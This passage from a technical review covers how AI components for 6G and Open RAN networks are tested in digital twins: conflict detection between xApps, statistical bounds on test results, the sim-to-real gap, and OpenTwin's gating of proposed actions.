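Measurements can also be slightly wrong. *Lifecycle Management of Trustworthy AI Models in 6G Networks* (Parra-Ullauri, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the REASON project, reports a test of how much small input errors could affect an xApp that distinguishes two types of traffic. The twin used ns-3 to simulate 10, 20 or 30 devices in an area of 70 square metres. The devices could connect through 5G, Wi-Fi and LiFi, which sends data by light. A small neural network with 25 inputs classified 99% of the test data correctly.

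The team then calculated how far the network's outputs could move if the inputs changed slightly. (The paper gives the size of the change as 0.05 in one place and 0.05% in another.) The network was 99% accurate, but the output ranges for the two types of traffic were separate for only 50% to 51% of its correct predictions. This proves that those predictions would stay the same under such a change. The other correct predictions may also be stable, because the calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones.

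They also measured how much each input contributed to the predictions. The amount of data sent over Wi-Fi contributed most, which they attribute to a simulation that favours Wi-Fi. The model may therefore do worse at a site that sends more traffic over 5G, even if the two types of traffic are the same.

In REASON's workflow, the operator uses results like these to decide whether to release the model as an xApp. The case shows that the software can train, check and package a model, but the paper sets no minimum for the share of provably stable predictions. Because the xApp only labels traffic, the twin never had to respond to its actions. The test therefore provides no evidence about closed-loop control, and a good result would not have shown that the xApp improves the network. For the cell-switching model, the same stability calculation could identify switch-offs that a load error of one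 percentage point might reverse.

### Timing

An rApp that decides every 15 minutes has plenty of time to calculate, but the xApp that carries out its decisions may share a busy controller with other applications. To test this, Keysight's *RICtest* can emulate hundreds of base stations that report at intervals of less than 100 milliseconds. The operator can measure the time from a report to the resulting command, including the slowest cases, and check what happens when a command arrives after the load has changed.

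Running the emulator faster than real time saves days of testing, but all timers have to follow simulated time, or the speed-up can distort the component's behaviour. Suppose simulated time runs 24 times as fast as real time, and the component has a 30-minute timer that prevents repeated switching. If the timer follows the computer's clock, it lasts 12 simulated hours, and a cell that goes off in the evening cannot come back on before the morning rush.

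### Conflicts with other applications

A component that behaves well alone may still clash with another application that controls the same cells. Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, use the O-RAN Alliance's three categories:

- In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter.
- In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that influence each other or the same measurement, and engineers can observe the connection.
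- In an implicit conflict, such a connection exists but is not observable.

Energy saving and load balancing can conflict indirectly. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), an earlier paper by Wadud and colleagues, describes an energy-saving xApp that switches off lightly loaded cells and a load-balancing xApp that adjusts handover offsets, which affect when devices move to a neighbouring cell.

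In this invented example, coverage cell A and capacity cell B share a site, and C is a neighbouring coverage cell. The energy-saving application switches B off when B's load is below 15% and it predicts that A's load will stay at or below 85%. It switches B back on when A's load exceeds 95%. When the loads of A and C differ by at least 30 percentage points, the load balancer moves traffic that uses 10 resource blocks from the fuller cell to the emptier one. For simplicity, traffic needs the same number of blocks in every cell.

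| Situation | Coverage cell A | Capacity cell B | Neighbour C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 of 50 blocks (60%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Only energy saving acts | 40 of 50 (80%) | Off | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Only load balancing acts | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Both act at once | 50 of 50 (100%) | Off | 35 of 50 (70%) |

Each application alone leaves cell A at 80%, so each would pass a separate test with a limit of 84%, but together they fill the cell. In the next period, the energy-saving application wakes B, which takes back 10 blocks of traffic, and the load balancer moves 10 blocks from A back to C. All three cells are then back in their starting state, and the cycle repeats. Cell A is full every other period, and users go through repeated handovers without benefit.

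Making the applications take turns, with fresh measurements in between, stops the cycle, but the order determines which application achieves its goal. If energy saving runs first, switching B off raises A to 80%. The gap between A and C is then too small for the load balancer to act, so C stays at 90%. If load balancing runs first, the energy-saving application leaves B on because switching it off would fill A. The timer that Kryszkiewicz and colleagues use would also stop the repeated switching. The operator has to decide whether relieving C is worth the energy that B uses.

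A simpler approach is to give one application priority. In *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025), two xApps on a test network changed the radio capacity of the same slice, a part of the network reserved for a particular service. Whenever their commands clashed, the controller rejected the second xApp's command. It found clashes by checking for commands with the same target, so it could miss a conflict like the one above, where one application switches a cell and the other changes handover settings.

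PACIFISTA finds conflicts between applications before release. It runs each application in a test environment, records the distributions of its settings and the resulting measurements, and compares them with those of other applications. The operator sets a tolerance between 0 and 1, and the system holds back an application whose conflict score is too high. In experiments with a tolerance of 0.25, the system allowed a pair of xApps with a 16% difference in broadband throughput and rejected a pair with a difference of about 32%.

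Brach del Prever and colleagues also ran an energy-saving xApp and a throughput-maximizing xApp together. Throughput was about half what the throughput xApp achieved alone, and the network used more resource blocks than with the energy-saving xApp alone, so neither xApp reached its goal. The effect is real, but the experiment had only one base station and six devices, and both xApps drew their settings at random around fixed averages. Two trained models that respond to the network might conflict less, or in more complicated ways.

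Separate profiles would also understate the conflict in the worked example, because the overload appears only when both applications act. PACIFISTA can profile several applications as if they were one, which is a better test for applications that will share cells. But ten applications already form 45 pairs, and each pair needs tests at different traffic levels, so an operator would probably start with the pairs that affect the same cells.

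Wadud and colleagues add an option to wait. In their example, a coverage application asks for 1 dB more transmit power while an energy-saving application asks for 1 dB less, so the predicted signal stays the same. The operator's minimum is −95 dBm. In ten calibration runs, 95% of the prediction errors were at most 3.36 dB, and the system uses this value as a margin on either side of the minimum. It accepts both requests if the predicted signal is at least −91.64 dBm and intervenes if it is below −98.36 dBm. In between, it holds back the power cut and waits up to two half-second cycles for new measurements.

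They tested this in a simulated network with 13 base stations and 117 devices. Compared with always favouring the coverage application, their method raised throughput from 76.80 to 80.15 megabits per second and cut energy use by 0.7%. In 20 runs not used for calibration, the error range covered 94.7% of cases, close to the intended 95%. But the calibration and test runs came from the same simulator, and they warn that the method may do worse in a real network with less predictable signals.

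Tests of xApp conflicts over real radio links still use few devices. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) covers all three categories of conflict over the air with five commercial devices, and the earlier testbed studies in its comparison used one and three devices. Researchers therefore still study conflicts across many cells mainly in twins and emulators.

### Commercial test tools

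Operators do not have to build all of this themselves. Keysight's emulator offers four kinds of test:

- performance, which measures whether the controller can handle the expected number of messages
- conformance, which checks messages against the O-RAN specifications
- interoperability, which checks whether products from different suppliers work together
- use-case validation, which runs an xApp or rApp in closed loop

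Only use-case validation tests whether the component makes good decisions. A cell-switching xApp could pass the other three and still send a correctly formatted command that switches off the wrong cell.

VIAVI's tool can emulate 10,000 devices and up to 5,000 cells. It scores an application against a neural network's prediction of the best possible actions, which VIAVI calls a "Golden Standard". This can show developers how much the application could still improve, but the prediction could be wrong. The operator should keep the existing rule as a baseline because its behaviour in the live network is already familiar.

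VIAVI's *AI RAN Scenario Generation and the RAN Digital Twin* (2026) reports that typical test programmes improve the targeted measurements by 10% to 20%, and that developers refine and retest their models until they reach the target. This retesting turns the test scenarios into training data, so the operator should withhold some scenarios from the developers until the final test. VIAVI says its twin "accurately predicts how the real network will respond", but the article gives no measured errors to support this.

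NVIDIA's *Intent-Driven RAN Energy Efficiency Blueprint* combines VIAVI's simulator with a language model. The operator writes an instruction, such as to keep throughput above a minimum, and the language model turns it into database queries on 15-minute measurements. The system then proposes putting each capacity cell to sleep, waking it or leaving it alone. It blocks sleep when throughput is below the minimum, and the simulator recalculates the measurements after each action. The queries are easier to inspect than a neural network's direct output. But the language model can write different queries for similar instructions, so the operator would have to test the queries it intends to use and rerun the tests when they change.

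*A Unified E2E Energy Efficiency Testing Framework for Open RAN* notes that testers can reproduce the same cells and traffic in different emulators, so the operator could repeat the final scenarios in a second emulator with different assumptions.

### How much a clean run proves

Suppose the component fails in a fraction $p$ of runs and the runs are independent. The probability of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

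$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 clean runs, the bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Whether that is low enough depends on what each run tests. If each run tests one decision, an operator that makes one decision per cell every 15 minutes across 10,000 cells makes $10{,}000 \times 96 = 960{,}000$ decisions a day, and a 1% failure rate would mean 9,600 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 clean runs cannot rule out 9,600. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 2.9 million independent clean decisions.

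If each run is a whole night across the network, 300 clean runs bound the rate of bad nights at about 1%, or three to four a year. This is a much stronger result, but at real-time speed, 300 eight-hour nights take 100 days on one test system.

Independent samples are hard to obtain. The 72 hours in ONDT contain 288 quarter-hours per cell, but neighbouring quarter-hours are very similar and all of them come from three days, so the effective sample size is much closer to three than to 288.

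A result with no failures can also rest on only a few cases. Wadud and colleagues never saw the signal fall below the minimum after their system accepted conflicting requests. In the run they break down in detail, however, the system accepted only 19 of 400 conflicts unchanged. Even if those 19 were independent, seeing no failures among them would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%.

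One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. If developers then change the component, the earlier clean runs no longer count in full, because they tested a different version. The new version also needs testing on new scenarios, since the developers have already seen the one that caused the failure.

The bound applies only to the kinds of scenarios in the sample. If stadium events affect 1% of nights, 300 randomly chosen nights will include about three event nights, which is too few to establish much. An operator that wants a 1% bound for event nights needs 300 runs of event nights, with different crowd sizes and arrival times. The bound also applies only to behaviour in the twin. If a building is missing from the twin's map, it is missing from all 300 runs, and another 3,000 runs would not reveal the error.

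## Why a component that passes in the twin can fail in the live network

The failure rates in the previous section apply to the twin. How a component performs after release also depends on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between its performance in the twin and in the real network. For a policy $\pi$, the gap is $V_{\text{twin}}^{\pi} - V_{\text{real}}^{\pi}$, where $V_{\text{twin}}^{\pi}$ and $V_{\text{real}}^{\pi}$ are the total rewards it earns in the twin and in the real network.

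The size of the gap depends partly on where the twin's errors are. If the twin overestimates the signal in a park where the component never switches a cell, the error doesn't affect the result, so even a poor twin can produce a small gap. A twin with good average fidelity can still produce a large gap if its few errors fall on the cells that the component switches off.

### Where the gap comes from

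The most familiar cause is a wrong radio or traffic model in the twin. In the earlier example, users needed 1.8 resource blocks on the coverage cell for each block they had before, but the twin's model allotted only one.

Simplified protocol behaviour causes errors that are mostly brief. *6GAgentGym* (2026) tests language-model agents that manage a network inside a fast learned substitute for the simulator ns-3, then replays their actions in ns-3 on 120 tasks. Success rates fell by an average of 2.2 percentage points, with a range of 0 to 3.3. On the hardest tasks, where the agent has to restore a degraded network, the drop was about 4 points. This is probably because the substitute only approximates handover timing and the way queues empty. But there were only 40 of these tasks, so 4 points is one or two tasks per agent. The replay kept the recorded actions, so the agents could not react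 when ns-3 responded differently.

Vendor-specific software is harder to copy in the twin. Vendors keep their schedulers secret, and their base stations may also take different times to wake a cell. A base station may also acknowledge a command without carrying it out.

Measurements can also arrive later in the live network than in the twin. Suppose the load on a coverage cell rises by 5 percentage points per quarter-hour in the early evening, and the component wakes the capacity cell at 84%. If reports arrive a quarter-hour late, the component receives a value of 80% when the load is already 85%. It wakes the capacity cell when it receives the 85% value, and by then the load is 90%.

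Users and their apps also react when throughput drops. Video apps lower the picture quality, and some people stop using their phones. Both reactions reduce the load, which the component may treat as low demand and keep the capacity cell off. A twin that gives each device a fixed throughput, as the emulator in the ONDT test did, cannot reproduce this.

The last cause is that training, or any search for the best policy, favours actions whose benefit the twin overestimates. Suppose 100 versions of a component would all save 10% in the live network, and the twin's estimate of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The version that looks best will appear to save about 15%. If the twin fails to predict some overloads, the same selection favours versions that cause them. This may have happened to the rival of MobiWM whose policy cut traffic per watt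 by 69%.

### A worst-case bound on the gap

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how far apart the two values can be. It treats the twin and the network as Markov decision processes, in which the current state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of each next state. For cell switching, the state could be the load of every cell and whether it is on. The bound is

$$\left|V_{\text{real}}^{\pi}-V_{\text{twin}}^{\pi}\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

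- $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now.
- $\epsilon_R$ is the reward error, the largest difference between the twin's reward and the network's for any state and action.
- $\epsilon_P$ is the transition error, the most by which the two can disagree about the probability of any set of next states. It runs from 0 to 1.
- $R_{\max}$ is the maximum reward per step.

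*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives an equivalent form with a transition error twice as large and a 2 in the denominator.

Take $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards from 0 to 1, no reward error and a transition error of 0.01. With quarter-hour steps, a reward one day ahead counts 38% as much as one now. The highest possible total is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, and the bound is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.01 \times 1}{0.01^2} = 99$$

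The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing, because a component that scores a perfect 100 in the twin could score as low as 1 in the network without violating it.

The square in the denominator comes from two worst-case assumptions. Each wrong prediction may cost all future reward, and a new one may occur at every step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this counts some of the damage twice. Adding 1% of misplaced probability per step reaches 100% after 100 steps, but at least $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of the probability is still in the right place by then. For rewards from 0 to 1, their bound in the notation above is

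$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_P)}$$

which comes to about 50 in the example. No smaller bound can hold in general, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In network terms, service in the twin stays perfect, while the real network has a 1% chance per quarter-hour of a total failure that nobody ever repairs.

In practice, operators repair failures. If the network had a 25% chance of recovery in each quarter-hour, so that a failure lasted an hour on average, the loss would be about 3.7 instead of 50. Without repairs, halving the twin's transition error would reduce the loss only to 33. In this example, at least, quick recovery reduces the loss much more than a more accurate twin does.

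The bound compares one policy in two environments. If a policy is optimal in the twin, its loss relative to the best policy for the real network can be up to twice this bound, or 99.5 in the example. Lobel and Parr's improvement therefore offers little benefit for a component trained in the twin.

### The bisimulation bound

The transition error also treats harmless differences as total failures. If the twin predicts with certainty that a cell's load will be 40% and it turns out to be 41%, the two distributions have no overlap and the error is 1. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *Provable Performance Bounds for Digital Twin-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks*, use a bisimulation metric instead, which measures how much a difference between states matters for future rewards:

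$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big\{ \left|R(s,a)-R'(s',a)\right| + \gamma\, W\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P'(\cdot \mid s',a);\, d\big) \Big\}$$

Here $s$ is a state of the network and $s'$ a state of the twin, $R$ and $R'$ are their rewards for action $a$, and $P$ and $P'$ are the probabilities of the next states. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance $d$ that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Because $d$ appears on both sides, the calculation starts with $d = 0$ and reapplies the equation until the values settle. A load of 41% instead of 40% now adds little to $d$, unless the difference changes the later rewards.

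The result is a bound on the policy's loss in the real network relative to the best possible policy there:

$$V_{\text{real}}^{*}-V_{\text{real}}^{\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,d_{\max}+\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L_{\text{twin}}$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance between any state and its copy in the twin, and $L_{\text{twin}}$ is the policy's largest loss relative to the best policy in the twin. The two terms separate the twin's faults from those of incomplete training, so engineers can work on each independently.

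At $\gamma = 0.99$, however, the multipliers are 200 and 199. With rewards from 0 to 1, the highest possible total is 100, so the bound is useless once $d_{\max}$ reaches 0.5, even for a policy that is perfect in the twin. If the twin is exact except that it overstates every reward by 0.01, the error accumulates over future steps, so $d_{\max}$ can reach 1 and the bound 200. The simulation lemma limits the loss to 2, and the true loss is zero because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

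The bisimulation bound is tighter than older bisimulation bounds, but not always tighter than the simulation lemma. In *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Tao, Xu and You acknowledge that most of their results become infinite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This is a limitation for operators, who usually care about long-term averages. In *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), they report that $2d_{\max}$, without the division by $1-\gamma$, was at least as large as the loss in every test on small random problems. This would give a sensible bound of 2 in the reward example, but they have not proved that it always holds.

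The digital-twin version assumes that the twin and the network have the same states and actions. Each state must also contain everything that affects the next state, but 15-minute averages leave some of this information out. The method also requires estimates of the network's transition probabilities for every action in every state, including the dangerous ones.

That last requirement is probably the hardest to meet. Even three cells with ten load levels each have 1,000 combined states. The formula in Tao and colleagues' paper on digital twins requires about 18 billion observations for each state and action to estimate a simpler version of the distance to within 1 at 95% confidence. At one observation every 15 minutes, collecting that many would take more than 500,000 years. The formula is conservative, but Tao and colleagues checked only a few representative states in their own experiment.

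### Sim2Field: from ray tracing to a real phone

Measured transfers are more informative than these bounds, but there are few of them. In *Sim2Field*, Ford, Madadi and colleagues (2025) took a learned channel estimator from simulation to an over-the-air test at Samsung. To decode a phone's signal, a base station first uses pilot symbols with known values to estimate how the radio channel has distorted the signal. Noise makes the raw estimate imprecise. The Samsung model reduces this noise with a type of neural network common in image processing.

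The team built three-dimensional scenes, traced rays through them with Sionna and then added the faults of real radio hardware to the training data. On their own base station, for example, the median power differed by as much as 1.5 dB between antennas. They used simulated data to test three of these faults, which even a perfect map of the city would not capture, by leaving each out of training but keeping it in the test. Omitting timing errors raised the estimation error by up to 0.79 dB, or about 20%. Omitting the differences between antennas raised it by up to 0.65 dB, and omitting the receiver's uneven frequency response raised it by up to 0.33 dB.

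The next test used a real base station and a Samsung S24 phone, connected by cables to a channel emulator. The team trained the model on two standard statistical channels and tested it on a third with much longer echoes. Throughput was up to 41% higher than with a conventional estimator when the signal was slightly weaker than the noise and interference, at about −1 dB. Above 2 to 3 dB, the two methods performed about the same.

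For the over-the-air test, the phone was in a laboratory 15 metres from the base station, without a line of sight. People walking around made separate runs hard to compare, so the team ran both estimators at the same time on the same received signals. The learned estimator, trained on a ray-traced model of the room, achieved up to 40% more throughput at a target signal quality of 5 dB, where the emulator results would have suggested almost no gain. The emulator test was a poor guide to the laboratory result. It underestimated the gain, possibly because the channel and the training data were different.

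Site-specific training also seemed to help:

| Training data | Block errors | Throughput (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 3GPP channels | 18% | 19 |
| 3GPP channels and ray tracing of other places | 16% | 20 |
| Ray tracing of the test room | 16% | 22 |

The last model's throughput was 16% higher than the first's. These are single figures from one room, without margins of error, so the difference between 19 and 20 could easily be chance.

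This is good evidence that a model can learn from ray-traced data and then work on real equipment. Cell switching is a harder case because a switching model, unlike an estimator, controls which cells are on and so affects where users connect. The parallel comparison wouldn't work for a switching model, since a cell cannot be on and off at the same time.

### Controllers on real equipment

Tao and colleagues tested controllers on a real wireless network with three users: a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone. They used recorded data to build hundreds of simulated environments, calculated each one's bisimulation distance from the real network, and trained a controller in each to share out upload capacity. They then ran every controller on the real network. The worst loss of throughput, relative to the best controller, rose roughly in proportion to the distance. A simpler measure that compares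 only one step at a time was a weaker predictor.

An operator could therefore use the distance to choose between candidate twins before training anything, even if the formal guarantee is useless. But the evidence comes from a single small network, and a test with three users is little guide to what happens when a cell closes and its traffic moves to a neighbour.

Many studies stop before live testing. *ARIADNE* (2026) trains a controller for link adaptation, which sets how much data to pack into each transmission, and the controller's rewards improved in three simulated radio environments. A second controller learned from logs of a real 5G test network, but neither controller has controlled that network. Both chose different settings from the conventional rule, which the paper treats as a sign that they found operating points the rule misses. This interpretation may be right, but the logs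 contain only the conventional scheduler's choices, so they offer little evidence of how the new settings would have performed.

### What randomization, fitting and fine-tuning can repair

Domain randomization trains the component in many versions of the simulator with different settings. Ford and colleagues suggest moving devices, adding random obstacles and changing wall materials. For the cell-switching example, engineers could vary the number of blocks that the coverage cell needs for each moved block between 1 and 2. If the coverage cell is using 30 of its 50 blocks and 10 more are moved to it, its load would range from 80% to 100%. A component that must keep the load below 84% in every version would leave the capacity cell on. This would prevent the overload at 1.8 but give up the savings at sites where the true value is 1.

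Engineers can avoid some of this caution by fitting the simulator to measurements. If records from nights with the cell off give a value near 1.8, they can narrow the range around it, but they can't do this for a cell that has never been off. MORPH's mixed reward works similarly, because its measured part penalizes allocations that the protocol software cannot deliver. However, Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues tested it only over a simulated radio link.

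Fine-tuning adjusts the component on the real network, with the vendor's software and real delays. *Towards Practical Operation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Real-World Network Management* (2024) recommends randomization first, then a few live interactions, with constraints or penalties to discourage poor service. It adds that the real network must provide the same inputs and actions as the simulator. For example, a component trained on each user's throughput cannot run on a network that reports only cell averages.

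Thirty nights of fine-tuning also have a 74% chance of missing a situation that occurs on 1% of nights. Fine-tuning may even make the component worse in such situations, so the component should go through the twin tests again afterwards.

| Cause of the gap | Randomized simulator | Fitting to measurements | Live fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong radio or traffic model | Helps if the range includes the true values | Helps where records exist | Helps in conditions that occur during the trial |
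| Simplified protocols | Helps only with effects the simulator can vary | Corrects averages better than brief events | Helps |
| Vendor-specific software | Covers guesses about timing | Helps if the vendor or logs reveal the behaviour | Helps, until the vendor updates the software |
| Late or missing measurements | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| User reactions | Needs a model of the reactions | Needs records of earlier switch-offs | Helps slowly, at users' expense |
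| Policy that benefits from the twin's errors | Helps, because an action must work in many versions | Removes known errors, but retraining may find others | Can expose the error, at users' expense |

### NVIDIA's claim that a twin removes the risk

NVIDIA says operators hesitate to run aggressive algorithms on live networks because they could cause outages. It says its Aerial Omniverse twin "removes this risk" by letting operators validate every change before it reaches a user, and it promises updates with "zero network downtime".

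The operator's production base-station software can switch between the real radio environment and the simulated one, so engineers can test the same software that runs in the live network. This removes one large source of error, at least for operators whose base stations run on NVIDIA's platform. Engineers can also record the radio conditions around a faulty cell and replay them until they find the bug.

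But the software still depends on simulated radio signals and traffic. NVIDIA's roadmap lists vegetation, hilly terrain and calibrated building materials as additions in releases 1.4 and 1.5, so an operator that validated a component in release 1.3 would have tested it without simulated trees. A twin can also leave out hardware faults, like those in Sim2Field, and users putting their phones away.

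A twin greatly reduces the risk from training, because the thousands of bad decisions a controller makes while it learns affect only simulated users. It can also catch crashes, wrong units, repeated switching and conflicts with other applications that the engineers have included in the twin. It is much less likely to catch errors in its assumptions or problems caused by events that nobody thought to simulate.

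How much the twin improves network safety also depends on how the operator uses its results. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 updates would cause an outage, and the twin catches 18 of them. The risk per update falls from 2% to 0.2%. But if the operator then trusts the twin enough to release ten times as many updates without live trials, the network will have as many outages as before.

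## OpenTwin: a twin that screens each action before it is applied

Testing a component before release requires anticipating the situations it will face later. *OpenTwin* instead keeps a twin running alongside the network and uses it to check each action an xApp proposes. If the range of likely outcomes includes an unacceptable one, the system blocks the action before it reaches the base station. The operator sets an error budget, such as 10%, for how often the system may be wrong.

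The system, which researchers at North Carolina State University built, works in five steps:

1. Infer simulator settings that would produce the network's measurements.
2. Run the simulator with several candidate settings and keep the closest match.
3. Correct the simulator's output after each new report from the network.
4. Track the remaining error, and rebuild the twin if it grows.
5. Admit or refuse each proposed action.

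### Inferring the settings

OpenTwin starts from the KPMs that the network reports over E2, whereas most of the twins described so far start from a map or a scenario that engineers built by hand. A trained model estimates which settings, such as bandwidth, packet size and the distance between sites, would produce those measurements in the simulator, a version of ns-O-RAN.

To train the model, the team ran the simulator 300 times with different settings and recorded the resulting KPMs. The model is a set of boosted decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. The team put all the data from each run into either the training set or the test set to prevent leakage between neighbouring records.

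On the test runs, the average error was 4.4% for packet size and 10.8% for bandwidth, but 40.4% for the users' maximum speed and 146.6% for the size of the buffer that holds waiting packets. More training probably wouldn't fix the buffer estimate. The queues in these runs stayed far below the buffer's limit, so a larger or smaller buffer would have produced the same measurements.

OpenTwin then checks its estimate by running the simulator about 20 times with variations of the inferred settings and comparing each run with the network's measurements. In the team's tests, this reduced the deviation from 18.9% to 10.3%. A search that started from the middle of each setting's range only reduced it to 40.5%, so the trained model's first guess matters a lot.

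### Why a close match does not identify the network

The match improved, but only about four of the eleven continuous settings moved towards their true values. The team could check this because it knew the test network's settings, but an operator often would not know values such as users' speeds.

Different networks can produce the same measurements for different reasons. Suppose a phone's signal is twice as strong as the interference and noise combined, which is a signal quality of 3 dB. In the twin, the signal has a power of 10 units, against 4 of interference and 1 of noise. In the real network, the signal has 2.4 units, against 0.2 of interference and 1 of noise. Both ratios are 2, so comparing signal quality would not reveal the difference.

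Now the xApp proposes to switch off the neighbouring cell that causes the interference. The twin predicts that signal quality will rise to 10 dB, but in the real network it reaches only 3.8 dB. Each resource block therefore carries less data than predicted, and the remaining cell reaches capacity sooner. The signal quality measured before the switch-off would not have revealed the error.

*OpenTwin* therefore relies on the later steps to limit the damage if the inferred settings are wrong.

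### Correcting the twin as it runs

With inferred settings alone, the median KPM error ranged from 14.4% to 34.9% across seven network sizes, from 4 cells with 4 users to 16 cells with 16 users. Online correction reduced it to between 2.7% and 6.5%.

The correction combines two filters that estimate how the twin's output relates to the measured value. For example, if the twin keeps giving a load of 32% when the measured load is 40%, a filter can learn to multiply the twin's figure by 1.25. Recursive least squares suits gradual changes, while a Kalman filter adjusts faster after a jump. OpenTwin gives more weight to whichever has recently been more accurate. In 12 test pairs, half of them with drift, the blend had an average error of 5.89%, compared with 8.72% for the Kalman filter alone and 10.59% for recursive least squares.

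At five of the seven sizes, the corrected error was no larger than the baseline difference between two runs with different random seeds, and at the other two it was within a percentage point of that difference. In the fully simulated tests, however, a second run of the twin's own simulator was used in place of the real network, which makes a close match easier.

The team also ran a harder test against OpenAirInterface, which shares no code with the simulator. The test compared the only four KPMs that the two programs have in common, none of which measures signal quality. With steady traffic, average errors were between 0.2% and 4.9%. When traffic changed during the run, they were between 9.8% and 20.3%, although one run with an idle cell inflated these percentages.

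As with TwinRAN, a close match to current measurements is weak evidence that the twin can predict the effect of a switch-off. A correction factor of 1.25 may stop working once different users connect to the cell.

### Detecting drift

When the network changes too much for the correction to handle, OpenTwin has to infer the settings again. With an ordinary statistical test, checking for unusually high error after every report makes a false alarm more likely, because each check can produce one. On 5,000 samples without drift, such a test, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, raised a false alarm in 51% of trials when it ran after every sample. OpenTwin's detector did so in 2.3%.

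The detector accumulates evidence in a single number:

$$E_t=\sum_k \pi_k \prod_{r=1}^{t}\exp\left(\delta_k z_r-\frac{\delta_k^2}{2}\right)$$

Here $z_r$ is the twin's error at report $r$, measured in standard deviations above its normal average. Each $\delta_k$ is a possible increase in the error, and the weights $\pi_k$ add up to 1. The detector includes several possible increases because nobody knows in advance how large the drift will be. $E$ starts at 1 after each rebuild, and the alarm sounds when it reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm budget. With a budget of 0.001, the threshold is 1,000.

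In the team's simulations, the normal error averaged about 2.8% with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. If the error rises to 5.7%, $z$ is about 2. With a single possible increase of $\delta = 1$, each report multiplies $E$ by $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, and $E$ passes 1,000 at the fifth report.

While the twin is accurate, $E$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with €1 and plays games that are fair or unfavourable. The chance of ever reaching €1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however often anyone checks the total. Statisticians call this property anytime validity.

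The drawback is a slower response after a quiet period. With $\delta = 1$, 20 reports at the normal error shrink $E$ to $e^{-10}$, and the same drift then needs 12 reports instead of five to trigger the alarm. Including smaller values of $\delta$ shortens this delay. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops the framework behind this detector and also describes versions modelled on CUSUM, a classical method that discards old evidence against a change. Those versions limit the average frequency of false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

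The false-alarm limit also depends on what counts as normal. If the twin is less accurate every evening, its errors stay high for hours, and an ordinary evening can look like drift.

In the OpenAirInterface tests, the detector caught five of eight scripted traffic changes one report after they began, along with an unplanned failure of the traffic generator. Of the three changes without an alarm, one came during a rebuild, and the correction step absorbed the other two.

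### How the gate decides

Running the simulator for every proposed action would take minutes, so OpenTwin uses a short formula. If an xApp requests to switch off a cell that is carrying traffic, the formula assigns that traffic to the least-loaded neighbour. It then multiplies the traffic by a fixed factor, like $k$ in the earlier load formula, and lowers the users' estimated signal quality by a fixed margin. Real phones may well connect to a busier neighbour with a stronger signal, and the formula would then underestimate that neighbour's load.

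The gate adds a margin for error by a method called conformal prediction. In its basic form, the margin is a fixed radius that, say, 90% of past prediction errors stayed within, like the one Wadud and colleagues used for signal strength. This works if future errors resemble past ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed that assumption by adjusting the method after each outcome. OpenTwin applies the adjustment directly to the radius, as Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, also do:

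$$q_{t+1}=\max\{0,\; q_t+\gamma(\text{miss}_t-\alpha)\}$$

- $q_t$ is the current radius, as a percentage of the predicted value.
- $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the radius and 0 otherwise.
- $\alpha$ is the error budget.
- $\gamma$ is the step size, which sets how fast the radius changes.

The gate admits an action only if the whole predicted range lies inside the safe region, the set of outcomes that the operator accepts. As an invented example, suppose the operator caps the load of a coverage cell at 50% and the radius is 10% of the predicted load. If the twin predicts a load of 44% after a switch-off, the range runs from 39.6% to 48.4%, so the gate admits the action. If the prediction is 46%, the range extends to 50.6% and the gate rejects the action, even though the most likely outcome is acceptable.

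If the gate admits the first action and the load turns out to be 49%, the error is 5/44, or 11.4%, which is a miss. The new radius is $10 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.1) = 10.45$. With a load of 47%, the error would have been 6.8%, and the radius would have shrunk to $10 + 0.5 \times (0 - 0.1) = 9.95$.

The miss did no harm here because 49% is below the cap. But any admitted action that pushes the load above 50% must be a miss, because the gate only admits actions whose whole range is below 50%. Limiting the number of misses therefore also limits the number of harmful approvals.

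With several KPMs, the radius applies to their weighted average error. If load and signal quality have equal weights and the radius is 10%, the load prediction could be off by 20% when the signal prediction is exact. The range for a predicted load of 44% then extends to 52.8%, and the gate blocks the action. Monitoring more KPMs can therefore make the gate stricter.

### What the gate admitted

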